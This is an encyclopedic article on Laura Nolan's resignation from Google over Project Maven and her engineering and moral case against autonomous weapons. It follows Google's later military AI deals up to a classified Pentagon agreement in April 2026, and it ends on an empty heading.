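# Laura Nolan's resignation from Google over Project Maven and her campaign against autonomous weapons

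## Project Maven and Nolan's resignation, 2017 to 2018

Laura Nolan is an Irish software engineer who resigned from Google in June 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to analyse drone footage. She worked in Dublin as a site reliability engineer, keeping large computing systems running and planning for their failures. After leaving, she joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group that helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and she has since argued publicly for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

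Sources disagree about how long Nolan had been at Google when she resigned. *Internet Health Report* (2022), a Mozilla publication, gives nine years, but that figure appears in Mozilla's introduction to an interview with her about the affair, not in her own answers. USENIX's *Laura Nolan*, a speaker biography for a 2016 engineering conference, says she started in 2013, and a second USENIX biography, from 2017, says she had been there four years. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so about five years is more likely.

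### What Maven's software did

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, founded Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the US Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017). Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so Work told the new team to supply software that would detect objects, classify them and raise alerts, starting with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. He wanted working versions in 90-day sprints.

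Analysts, engineers and a data-labelling company marked objects in stored footage so that developers could train neural networks to recognise the same kinds of object in new video. According to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the first list had 38 classes of object. Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps, who led the team, hoped the software would eventually let one analyst do two or three times as much work. The Pentagon was reportedly using the software against Islamic State by December 2017.

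Maven, as Google worked on it, was a decision-support system, meaning software that finds or ranks possible targets and leaves the decision to strike to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force without a specific human command. If the software in a decision-support system mistakes a farm truck for a military vehicle, an analyst may notice the error, but an autonomous weapon that made the same mistake could attack the truck without any human review. Cukor told his audience in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

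In *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems*, writing about a later US Army exercise, Nolan granted that a system with a human decision-maker might not count as an autonomous weapon, though she thought it a significant step towards one. Project Maven shares components with autonomous weapons, since a weapon that picks its own targets also has to recognise objects. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, made that point in May 2018 in KQED's *Google Employees Quit in Protest Over Military Artificial Intelligence Program*, saying that autonomous weapons could arrive much sooner with Google building the key parts.

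### What Google asked Nolan to build

By late 2017 Nolan was the technical lead of a team that ran part of Google's cloud infrastructure. On a visit to San Francisco, she learned from another technical lead that her team would have to take part in a very big upcoming project to build air-gapped data centres, so that Google could process classified information. When she asked why the company would take on something so complex and expensive, she learned that it was for Project Maven.

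An air-gapped system has no physical connection to the internet or other outside networks. Google's ordinary services share storage, networking and monitoring, so a data centre cut off from the rest needs its own copy of whatever it would otherwise share. Keeping such a data centre running is reliability work, and Nolan's background was in data pipelines, alerting and networking. Business Post's *Google’s Dublin workers asked to work on US drone warfare project* matches her account. It reports that an Irish engineer who quit over the contract said managers had asked her to help develop a system to keep Pentagon data classified on Google's machines.

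Nolan was assigned to work on the secure infrastructure underneath the image recognition, which other people built. Some press accounts get this wrong. For example, Messier (2019) wrote in *Why Autonomous Battle Robots May Not Be a Good Thing After All* that Google had asked Nolan and others to build a system to help AI tell people from objects faster.

She did not think that this distanced her from the military work. Google could not take on classified work without somewhere to hold classified data, so all such work would depend on the data centres. She also made a broader argument in The Bend Bulletin's *In tech, workers fight for transparency* (2018). Engineers at a company like Google build systems that nearly every product uses. The storage system Colossus, for example, serves Search, Maps and Gmail. Most engineers there, she said, would find it very hard to be sure that their work did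 not contribute to military projects in some way, and if the organisation was doing something she found unacceptable, "then I was contributing to it". By the same reasoning, an engineer who maintained Gmail's storage also contributed to Maven. The argument does explain why moving to another team would not have solved her problem.

Other engineers had refused similar work. In June 2018, Gulf Times reported in *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* that a group known inside the company as the "Group of Nine" had refused to build an air-gap feature. One person said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, told the group the company would postpone the feature; another said the group had got the feature's scope reduced. The employees who described the episode would not name the nine, and Nolan does not say in her account that she was one of them.

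Google maintained that its Maven work used only unclassified data, which would not need an air gap. Nolan's colleague gave Maven as the reason for the data centres, but Gulf Times connected the air gap with a much larger contract that Google hoped to win. Both accounts could be true if the pilot ran on unclassified footage while Google prepared for later classified work, but this is an inference that Google did not confirm.

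### The click-on-a-house interface and the JEDI contract

In the Mozilla interview, Nolan described a much broader purpose for Maven than spotting trucks. She said the system would track every individual in an area in close to real time, including which buildings they entered and who came to their homes. People at Google "were talking about building" an interface, she said, that would let a user click on a house and see a timeline of all its inhabitants' interactions.

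The account of the planned interface rests on Nolan's word, but other reporting supports part of her broader description. Conger and Cameron wrote in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that Maven let the Pentagon track individuals as they came and went from different locations. The employees who later protested described software that would detect vehicles and other objects in wide-area footage and follow their movements.

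Google's description was far milder. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was supplying TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning toolkit, for an object-recognition pilot, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting* (2018) reported that the team was helping drone analysts aim bombing strikes better. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because Google was describing the software's task of marking objects in images and The Intercept was describing how analysts could use the marks. In either case, the person reviewing the images might be preparing a strike.

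Nolan considered the surveillance harmful even where no strike followed, so calling the work "non-offensive" did not address her objection. She cited *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report on a part of Pakistan under drone surveillance, where people were afraid to send their children to school or go to funerals when drones were overhead.

Nolan also thought that "the prize" for Google's executives was JEDI rather than Maven. JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, was a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth more than $10 billion, and Google was bidding for it at the time. She added that executives were not neutral judges of such work because they received much of their pay in stock.

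The sums make her reading plausible. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, at one point told staff that Maven was worth $9 million. According to later reports, Google expected $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million, which is still only a fortieth of the $10 billion JEDI contract. Google also lacked the certificates for sensitive government data that Amazon and Microsoft held, and without measures such as an air gap it might have struggled to win parts of JEDI. Gulf Times relayed a report that cloud staff had described Maven internally as "fast-tracking" a higher security authorisation. Air-gapped data centres are expensive, and JEDI would have justified them commercially far better than a $9 million pilot. None of this proves what the executives were thinking, and Nolan offered her reading as a belief.

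### The protest and her departure

Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* recounts that Google signed the Maven contract in September 2017 and tried to keep it quiet. Running the deal through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia, hid Google's part in it from the public. After the San Francisco meeting, Nolan raised her objections with "pretty much every senior person I could". She could not discuss the project outside Google, and colleagues told her that it could not be happening.

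Most staff outside the cloud unit learned of the contract in February 2018. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones had called attention to it in an internal blog post, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, and a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began to circulate that month. The affair became public on 6 March, when the news site Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's report.

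The letter reached the newspapers on 4 April. Its signatories wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked Pichai to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed the full text, which includes a reply to Greene's assurance to staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees answered that this ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military had the software it could easily use it to assist in those tasks.

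Signature counts differ mostly because people kept signing. The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported more than 3,100 in early April, and AFP's *Google worker rebellion against military project grows* (2018) reported about 4,000 in mid-May. In June, Gulf Times put the total at more than 4,000, or roughly 5% of full-time staff. A company spokesman played down the number in April, saying that most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain the project, according to press coverage excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

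On 14 May, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) relayed a Gizmodo report that about a dozen employees were resigning. Some objected to the work itself and others to the company's secrecy about it. One of those resigning, who was not named, had grown less and less impressed with how managers were treating people's concerns.

Greene told cloud staff on Friday 1 June that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in 2019. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* reports her saying that the company would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for it. Pichai published the company's AI principles on 7 June. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) gives both dates.

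Nolan left that same month. According to *Laura Nolan*, her biography on ICRAC's site, she signed the letter, campaigned against Maven inside Google and then resigned. Some profiles wrongly put her resignation before the protest.

The Bend Bulletin gives only the month of her departure, but Nolan has said that the AI principles were "the last straw", and Google published them six days after Greene's announcement. Unless she made up her mind on an early draft, she resigned after Google had decided to let the contract lapse, so her exit cannot have caused that decision. She was also probably not one of the dozen who resigned in May. Her signature and her months of complaints to senior staff could have contributed to the decision, as a small part of a very large protest.

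### Why the AI principles were the last straw

When Nolan left, just after the protesters had won, the contract still had months to run, and she read the principles as a sign that Google meant to continue the same kind of work.

In the document, Google listed applications it would not pursue. One entry covered weapons, along with anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. Another covered technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". A further paragraph made clear that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, and gave cybersecurity, training and search and rescue among the examples. (Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee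 revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, notes.)

It is hard to say that this wording excluded Maven. Google had always described the software as a tool for sorting images, so its "principal purpose" was analysis. Google did not define "directly facilitate", so it is unclear how many steps could separate flagging a vehicle from bombing it before the software's help no longer counted as direct. Nolan objected that the company had drawn its line in the wrong place. She told Mozilla that the weapon "is the tip of the spear" and that each use of it relies on a great deal of surveillance and analysis, which was the part that interested Google.

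That left only the surveillance clause to restrict projects like Maven, and she thought it restricted almost nothing. In her view, international norms on surveillance are whatever the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) want to do. She said that no treaties or commonly accepted rules existed. That overstates the law, since the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. Google's list also had a separate entry against technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Her practical point still holds, because the covenant does not specify how long a drone may watch a village or what software may infer from the footage. An American company with the Pentagon as its customer could readily conclude that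 a project like Maven broke no accepted norm.

Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the coalition then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, viewed the document more favourably than Nolan did and welcomed Google's pledge. Her campaign sought a ban on fully autonomous weapons, so a promise not to build AI for weapons was a clear gain for it. Nolan's concern was the work she had been asked to do, building data centres for classified surveillance data, which the principles would not have stopped.

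She also left because she could speak more freely from outside. In Internet Health Report's *Transcript* (2022), from a Mozilla podcast, she said that Google was very willing to do this sort of work and "just wanted to do it quietly". She told Mozilla that no single person has the power to stop the company, but that she could refuse to contribute and could talk about what she knew. She spoke to The New York Times that autumn, and Stop Killer Robots then asked whether she would come to the United Nations and explain what was wrong with AI weapons.

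## Nolan's argument against autonomous weapons, from 2018

### From Google to the United Nations

The campaign that invited Nolan to the United Nations had been running since 2012. She was not one of its founders, though some short biographies could suggest it. Her connection is through ICRAC, whose members are experts in fields such as robotics, arms control and humanitarian law, and which lists her as its IT secretary. She also started TechWontBuildIt Dublin, a group for technology workers.

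The campaign did most of its lobbying at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Nolan represented tech workers' views there in 2021, according to Liz O'Sullivan in an interview with Angwin (2021). O'Sullivan, another ICRAC member, had left the computer-vision company Clarifai in 2019 because it would not pledge to avoid work on autonomous weapons.

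Nolan's more recent talks are mostly about ordinary software, and she retracts nothing in them. In October 2025, for example, she ran a session on which tasks engineers can reasonably delegate to AI (Nolan and Murphy, 2025, *Responsible Use of ML in SRE Work*). Her case against the weapons is therefore still the one she made between 2019 and 2022.

### Why testing cannot find every fault

In *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, Nolan acknowledged the ethical, political and legal objections to autonomous weapons, then made a separate case as an engineer. She wrote that all software has bugs and that testing cannot find them all, because software has state. A program's state is the values of all its variables at a given moment. Every extra variable multiplies the number of possible states, and the operating system has state of its own.

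For example, a program with just 50 independent yes/no variables has 2^50 possible states, or about 1.1 × 10^15. A test rig that checked a million of them every second would need about 36 years to finish, and a 51st variable would double the time. Engineers cope by testing from a freshly started, predictable state, but a weapon that had been running for three weeks could be in a state that nobody had ever tested.

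Competent engineers, though, sort states into classes that the program should treat alike, then test a few members of each class and the boundaries between them, rather than testing every state. If a program only has to detect whether a drone is above or below 100 metres, testing every altitude up to 5,000 metres adds little. The 36 years are therefore much less worrying. But the method works only as well as the engineers' classes match what the program does, and a bug is often a mismatch between the two. The classes are also much harder to define for a neural network that recognises objects, since nobody can list in advance all the images of a truck that the network will treat alike.

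Mathematical proof is a stronger reply to Nolan's argument than testing. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. Such a proof covers every state that meets its assumptions, however many there are. Nolan granted that methods exist for building safety-critical software, but wrote that research on safety-critical autonomous systems was in its infancy and that the problem might be unsolvable. The limits of proof give her some support, because engineers can prove only what they can state exactly. They can state that a program never reads outside its own memory, but whether a man in an image is a lawful target depends on facts about him that are not in the code.

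### Hacking and deception

Nolan also argued that nobody has ever built a computing system that cannot be hacked. Attackers have got into air-gapped systems and remotely operated drones. She thought the problem would be worse with autonomous weapons because, with no one directly controlling them, an attacker might change their behaviour without anyone noticing straight away.

Autonomy does remove one way to interfere with a drone. A piloted drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam or try to take over. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons. He said in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, from March 2026, that some Ukrainian drones can now continue to the target by themselves if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. Such a weapon may be harder to hijack in flight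 than the drones Nolan had in mind. But without a link nobody can watch it or call it back, so her worry about unnoticed changes applies in full if someone tampered with its software before launch.

Her point about perception is harder to answer. She expected many autonomous weapons to use AI to identify targets, and people can fool both object recognition and lidar, which senses surroundings with laser light. AI also does badly in settings unlike those it was trained for. Both problems arise in war, because the enemy tries to deceive the software and keeps changing tactics. O'Sullivan had seen strange failures at Clarifai, where a model mistook a baby for a bicycle and no developer could explain why.

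### Whether machines would err less than soldiers

The main reply to Nolan's engineering case is that soldiers misidentify people too. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argued in a 2023 paper that war fought by machines would eventually be more humane than war fought by people. Heller (2025) answered his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Under his test, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can show that the weapon can comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers. Heller thought machines might pass soon in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities it could take decades or never happen.

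He also applied the objection about testing to human soldiers, arguing that no army can train them for every situation and no exercise can reproduce the fear of death, which he ranked above noise, heat and fatigue as a cause of bad decisions. Machines feel no fear, and they can train in many more situations because they don't have to eat or sleep.

More training helps an autonomous weapon only if the training resembles the war in which it is used. More simulator runs will not prepare it for a trick that the simulator leaves out. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, objected that developers tend to build and test autonomous systems on limited data, some of it synthetic and some inappropriate.

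In the abstract for a 2022 conference talk, *Killer Robots Considered Harmful*, Nolan set the argument that machines would be more precise against the poor record of highly automated systems in complex, high-stakes settings. O'Sullivan called the precision argument "faith-based" and added a point about scale, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose soldiers hit the wrong people in 10 of every 100 strikes and machines in only 5. If the machines make it easy to carry out 1,000 strikes where the army used to carry out 100, wrongful strikes rise from 10 to 50. Heller's comparison of weapon and soldier in the same situation would not account for the increase in the number of strikes.

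The matter can't be settled yet because, as the legal scholar Marta Bo, whom Heller was answering, pointed out, there are few statistics on human targeting errors to compare with the machines' errors. Heller called this a legitimate concern, though he thought that laboratory studies of decision-making and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy partly addressed it. On present evidence, Nolan's engineering argument is a good reason to distrust claims that the weapons are safe, but a weaker reason to think that they could never be safe.

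### Project Convergence and the approval button

Nolan doubted that keeping a person in charge of the final decision would deal with most of these faults, because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking. Her example was the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Investigators cited operators' overconfidence in it as a factor in several friendly-fire incidents. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez about Patriot incidents of this kind that happened in 2003.

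In 2020 Nolan applied the point to Project Convergence, a three-week US Army exercise that linked automated target selection to weapons. The network combined drone reconnaissance with other data and showed threats on a digital map. Soldiers could then use a smartphone app to fire missiles from drones. The Army boasted of firing on targets within 20 seconds of detecting them.

Those 20 seconds had to cover the whole process, so the person approving the strike had even less time. Nolan asked whether anyone could make a sound decision that quickly, or whether the operator was just pressing an "I-believe button". She thought the incentives made the problem worse, since an operator who stopped to check would slow down a system meant to be fast. She found nothing in the public reporting about how the Army had designed the interface around human limits, or whether it taught users where the targeting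 software was weak.

Twenty seconds may be enough for a final confirmation if analysts have already watched a missile launcher for an hour. It is much too short for an operator who first sees the target when the software flags it, and Nolan was writing about newly detected targets. Other figures suggest that the exercise was not unusual. Schwarz and Renic cite an account of people approving as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that Israeli intelligence officers admitted to spending about 20 seconds on individual strikes in Gaza.

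Heller accepted the research on automation bias but argued that the bias does harm only when the machine is wrong. When the machine is right, the danger is "undertrust", in which the operator overrides a correct recommendation. That is true, but the operator is there to catch wrong recommendations and doesn't know beforehand which ones they are.

In *Making your Automation a Better Team Player*, a talk about ordinary computer systems, Nolan (2023) cited research finding that specific recommendations make people worse at thinking of other explanations. She advised designers to show operators how a system works and what its limits are, and to let them explore the details. She was not talking about weapons, but a phone app that presents a target for approval is close to the opposite of what she recommended.

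The 2020 analysis also shows why she connected software like Maven's with autonomous weapons. Maven's software found objects in video and left an analyst to judge them. Project Convergence joined that kind of detection to a weapon, with a person's approval in between. If the person has no time to judge, the software is in effect choosing the target. Removing the approval step would take very little further engineering, so an army could get most of the way to an autonomous weapon without deciding to build one.

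### Meaningful human control and the existing rules

For this reason Nolan and the campaign wanted a general obligation rather than a ban on one technology. Their standard is meaningful human control, which requires that a person have enough information, time and authority to decide on each use of force. The campaign also wanted some outright prohibitions. O'Sullivan listed weapons that target people and weapons used in inhabited areas, but said the campaign did not want to outlaw defences against incoming rockets.

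That exception matters because autonomous weapons are not new. About 40 militaries have had them since the early 1980s, Horowitz said, including shipboard guns that can shoot down missiles faster than a crew could react. He also described radar-seeking missiles, which nobody controls after launch. If the enemy has put the radar on the roof of a school, the missile will still hit it. A rule requiring control until impact would ban weapons that militaries have used for decades and that are far more accurate than the area bombing they replaced.

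Much depends on what "meaningful" control means, and specialists disagree. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether a supervisor who cannot intervene in real time has meaningful control. According to *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), a weapon with no human in the loop can still be under such control if it carries out its user's will. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that policymakers need a careful classification of the ways people can control AI before they can write usable rules. Nolan's questions about time, training and interfaces are useful here because an inspector could check the answers.

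Horowitz thought that existing rules already covered much of this. The Pentagon requires testing before it fields a weapon, and separate rules based on the laws of war make commanders responsible for each use of force, whether the weapon is an autonomous drone or a bow and arrow. He added that soldiers' lives depend on their weapons, so armies have good reason to reject unreliable ones.

Nolan's evidence from Project Convergence counts against some of this. US defence advisers had proposed that the military should test AI systems for a well-defined use across their whole life cycle, but the Army praised an interface that let it attach new equipment to a drone without "time-consuming safety recertifications". Project Convergence was an exercise for trying things out, so this doesn't prove that the Army would skip the tests before a war, but it does show that the push for speed puts pressure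 on testing. Soldiers also want weapons that work, but that protects them better than it protects civilians on the other side.

Horowitz and Nolan agreed about automation bias, but he was less worried about rogue drones than about senior commanders trusting tools such as Maven Smart System. That system, the later version of Maven, gathers battlefield data into a dashboard and may recommend courses of action. Horowitz said the training and procedures that restrain troops in the field do not necessarily apply to their leaders.

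### What better technology would not fix

Nolan (2020), in *Why we must ban autonomous weapons*, separated the moral problems from the technical ones. Better engineering would weaken her arguments about bugs, hacking and faulty perception. Its effect on automation bias would be mixed, because people check a reliable machine even less, but the machine also makes fewer errors for them to miss.

Nolan's moral objection is that machines are not moral actors. She argues that they cannot "decide" to kill in any meaningful way and do not understand what it is to be human. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection. Heller replied that anyone who holds such a view must reject autonomous weapons even if they would kill fewer civilians, and he asked what difference the source of an error makes to a dead civilian. Schwarz and Renic answered that killing has moral meaning only for humans, and that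 the laws of war assume a person who understands the act and can take responsibility for it.

Nolan's claim that the laws of war are "far too complex for machines" is partly right. Heller argued that much of this law depends on things anyone can see, such as a uniform or raised hands, though he conceded that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. He is persuasive about uniforms, but the law also requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which cannot be determined from camera images.

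Scharre's example of human judgement was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system showed five incoming American nuclear missiles in 1983. Petrov knew the system was new and thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, and radar crews told him they saw nothing, so he reported a malfunction. Rodriguez suggested that today's language models might reason in a similar way. That is possible, but Petrov also had a few minutes, a second source of information and the authority to disagree. An operator with 20 seconds to press an approval button may have none of these.

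Some of Nolan's political arguments would get stronger as the weapons improved. She told Benson, in *A.I. experts say killer robots are the next 'weapons of mass destruction'*, that a despot would find it easier to have a few engineers run a fleet of weapons than to keep an army obedient. She also expected the weapons to spread to many countries, as drones had, so that no state would keep its advantage for long. These arguments are in some tension with her engineering case, in which the weapons don't work properly, but the two are compatible because a weapon that often kills the wrong people could still suit a ruler who didn't care.

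### Norms without full compliance

Nolan did not expect every state to obey a treaty. In the Internet Health Report interview, she pointed out that several states have nuclear weapons but a strong moral norm discourages them from using them. In 2019 Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, gave Benson another example, the United States, which had never joined the treaty against landmines but had largely stopped using them.

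The nuclear comparison makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is. Both morality and fear of retaliation restrain nuclear states, and nobody can hide a nuclear explosion. Two drones can look identical when only one of them picks its own targets, so a state could break a norm against autonomous weapons without anyone being able to prove it. Landmines are a closer parallel, since armies gave up a cheap and useful weapon largely because of the stigma.

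Nolan also saw autonomous weapons as "the canary in the coal mine" for automated decisions in general. She asked what hope there was for decisions about job applications and welfare benefits if people could not agree that automating the gravest decisions is a bad idea. Failure in Geneva would not decide those cases, because a government can limit its welfare software without giving a rival army an advantage. But the faults she described in targeting systems, such as an official approving a recommendation without time or information to question it, could also occur in a welfare office.

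## Google, Maven and the treaty talks after the resignation, 2018 to 2026

### Google's return to military work

Google let its Maven contract lapse in 2019, as Diane Greene had told staff it would. It had already withdrawn in October 2018 from the bidding for JEDI, the contract that Nolan believed its executives really wanted. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay about quitting Google's AI laboratory, Turner (2026) attributes that withdrawal to the AI principles. Google also said at the time that it lacked government certification for parts of the work. The protest deserves some credit for the withdrawal because it had pushed Google into writing the principles, but Google might well have lost the bid anyway.

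Google's caution ended in 2021, when it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from denying service to particular government bodies. Leaked training materials showed that Israel's defence ministry could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. In December 2022 Google also won a share of the $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract that replaced JEDI. Its pledge against weapons and surveillance work was in force throughout, which supports Nolan's reading in 2018 that the principles left plenty of room for military customers.

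Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. The new document has no equivalent of the 2018 section headed "Applications we will not pursue". Google now promises to develop AI where it expects the benefits to substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. Google gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as its reason, as quoted in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. It also said in the announcement that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments on national security.

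In 2019, an engineer who objected to a weapons contract could argue that it fell under Google's published list of banned uses. Since 2025, the same engineer would have to show that Google had weighed the benefits and risks wrongly, probably without seeing the contract. Turner objects that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that nobody can talk themselves out of it later. Hassabis told staff that the principles hadn't changed, which is hard to reconcile with the removal of the list.

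The change mattered less for software like Maven, because the old wording had never clearly ruled it out. Google still turns down some work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. According to The Next Web, Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

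### The classified agreement of April 2026

The Pentagon began offering Gemini, Google's main AI model, on its unclassified systems in December 2025, and by spring 2026 Google was negotiating to supply it for classified work. On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed. Their argument was based on the air gap, the same separation from outside networks that managers had wanted Nolan's team to build in 2017. Google cannot see what the military asks a model on a classified network, or what anyone does with the answers. The employees concluded that Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only by rejecting "any classified workloads".

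Google signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information reported the terms, which Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

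The restrictions are weak. "Should not" is weaker than "must not", nobody has said what oversight would count as appropriate, and Google could not detect a breach on an air-gapped network. If Gemini's filter blocked a request to rank a city's residents by how likely they were to be militants, the Pentagon could, under the reported terms, ask Google to loosen the filter, and Google could resist only by arguing that the use was unlawful. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that Google would be obliged to remove safeguards in such a case. He thought OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, unlike Google's, gave at least some guarantee against domestic surveillance, but warned that other clauses in the contract might undermine that guarantee.

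Google told Reuters that the agreement gave the Pentagon access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms", and that it still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of suppliers. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a visible penalty that refusal had not brought in 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

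The agreement and the drone contest show roughly what military work Google now accepts. It will sell a general-purpose model to a customer that plans strikes, but it may decline to build a device for commanding weapons. Nolan had objected to much the same distinction in the 2018 principles.

The 2026 letter failed where the 2018 letter had worked, partly because far fewer people signed it. It had about 1,000 signatures by early May, roughly 0.5% of a company of around 190,000, compared with about 5% in 2018. The earlier letter had also circulated for months. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many employees in 2026 did not know about the negotiations.

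Laura Nolan gave the same reporter other reasons. She said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers altogether. She also said that Google had learned from Maven to "crack down on internal communication", closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. She left in 2018, so she was presumably describing much of this from outside. If she is right, the protest's success helped make the next protest harder to organise.

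### Maven without Google

Maven continued after Google's contract ended. Clarifai had also been working on it, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over from Google. The programme grew from software that marked objects in drone video into the Maven Smart System, which puts drone, satellite and other intelligence on one map and helps staff turn a detection into a proposed target. People still decide on the strikes, so it remains a decision-support system.

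Emelia Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted the Maven system. With it, about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In 2017 Drew Cukor had hoped only for an analyst to do two or three times as much work. However, the comparison with Iraq does not measure mistakes, and the corps developed its methods largely in exercises.

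Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on Project Maven came out in 2026, has documented the project's use in war. An official at US Central Command told her in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. People checked the software's suggestions. The command had also tried a tool that recommended weapons and an order of attack, and found that the tool often did worse than human planners. American forces also used Maven to locate Russian equipment and passed the positions to Ukraine.

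Manson also reported that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those figures are more than two years old, and newer models probably do better. But the result in snow is a clear example of what Nolan had warned about, software failing in conditions unlike those it was trained for, and it can happen without any enemy action.

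In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion, more than a hundred times the $9 million that Greene had quoted to Google's staff. The system then had more than 20,000 users, and NATO had bought a version. The Next Web puts Palantir's Maven work at $13 billion by April 2026 but doesn't explain what that covers, so the contract ceiling is the safer figure.

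It is therefore hard to argue that the protest stopped the programme itself. Google's exit changed the supplier, and the new supplier's staff staged no comparable revolt. The protest may have slowed Maven by a year or two, since Google had some of the best computer-vision engineers in the world, but nobody can say how the software would have developed if Google had stayed.

There is better evidence that the protest made Google a less attractive supplier. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026, eight years after the protest, that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. Others in the administration worried that it would sign a new deal and then "bow out again". The damage was real and lasting, but much of it fell on Google. The Pentagon could protect itself by using several suppliers and writing contracts that gave them no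 say over how their technology was used, and by 2026 it was doing both. It may have wanted such terms anyway, but officials who remembered Maven would have had one more reason to insist on them.

### The review conference of November 2026

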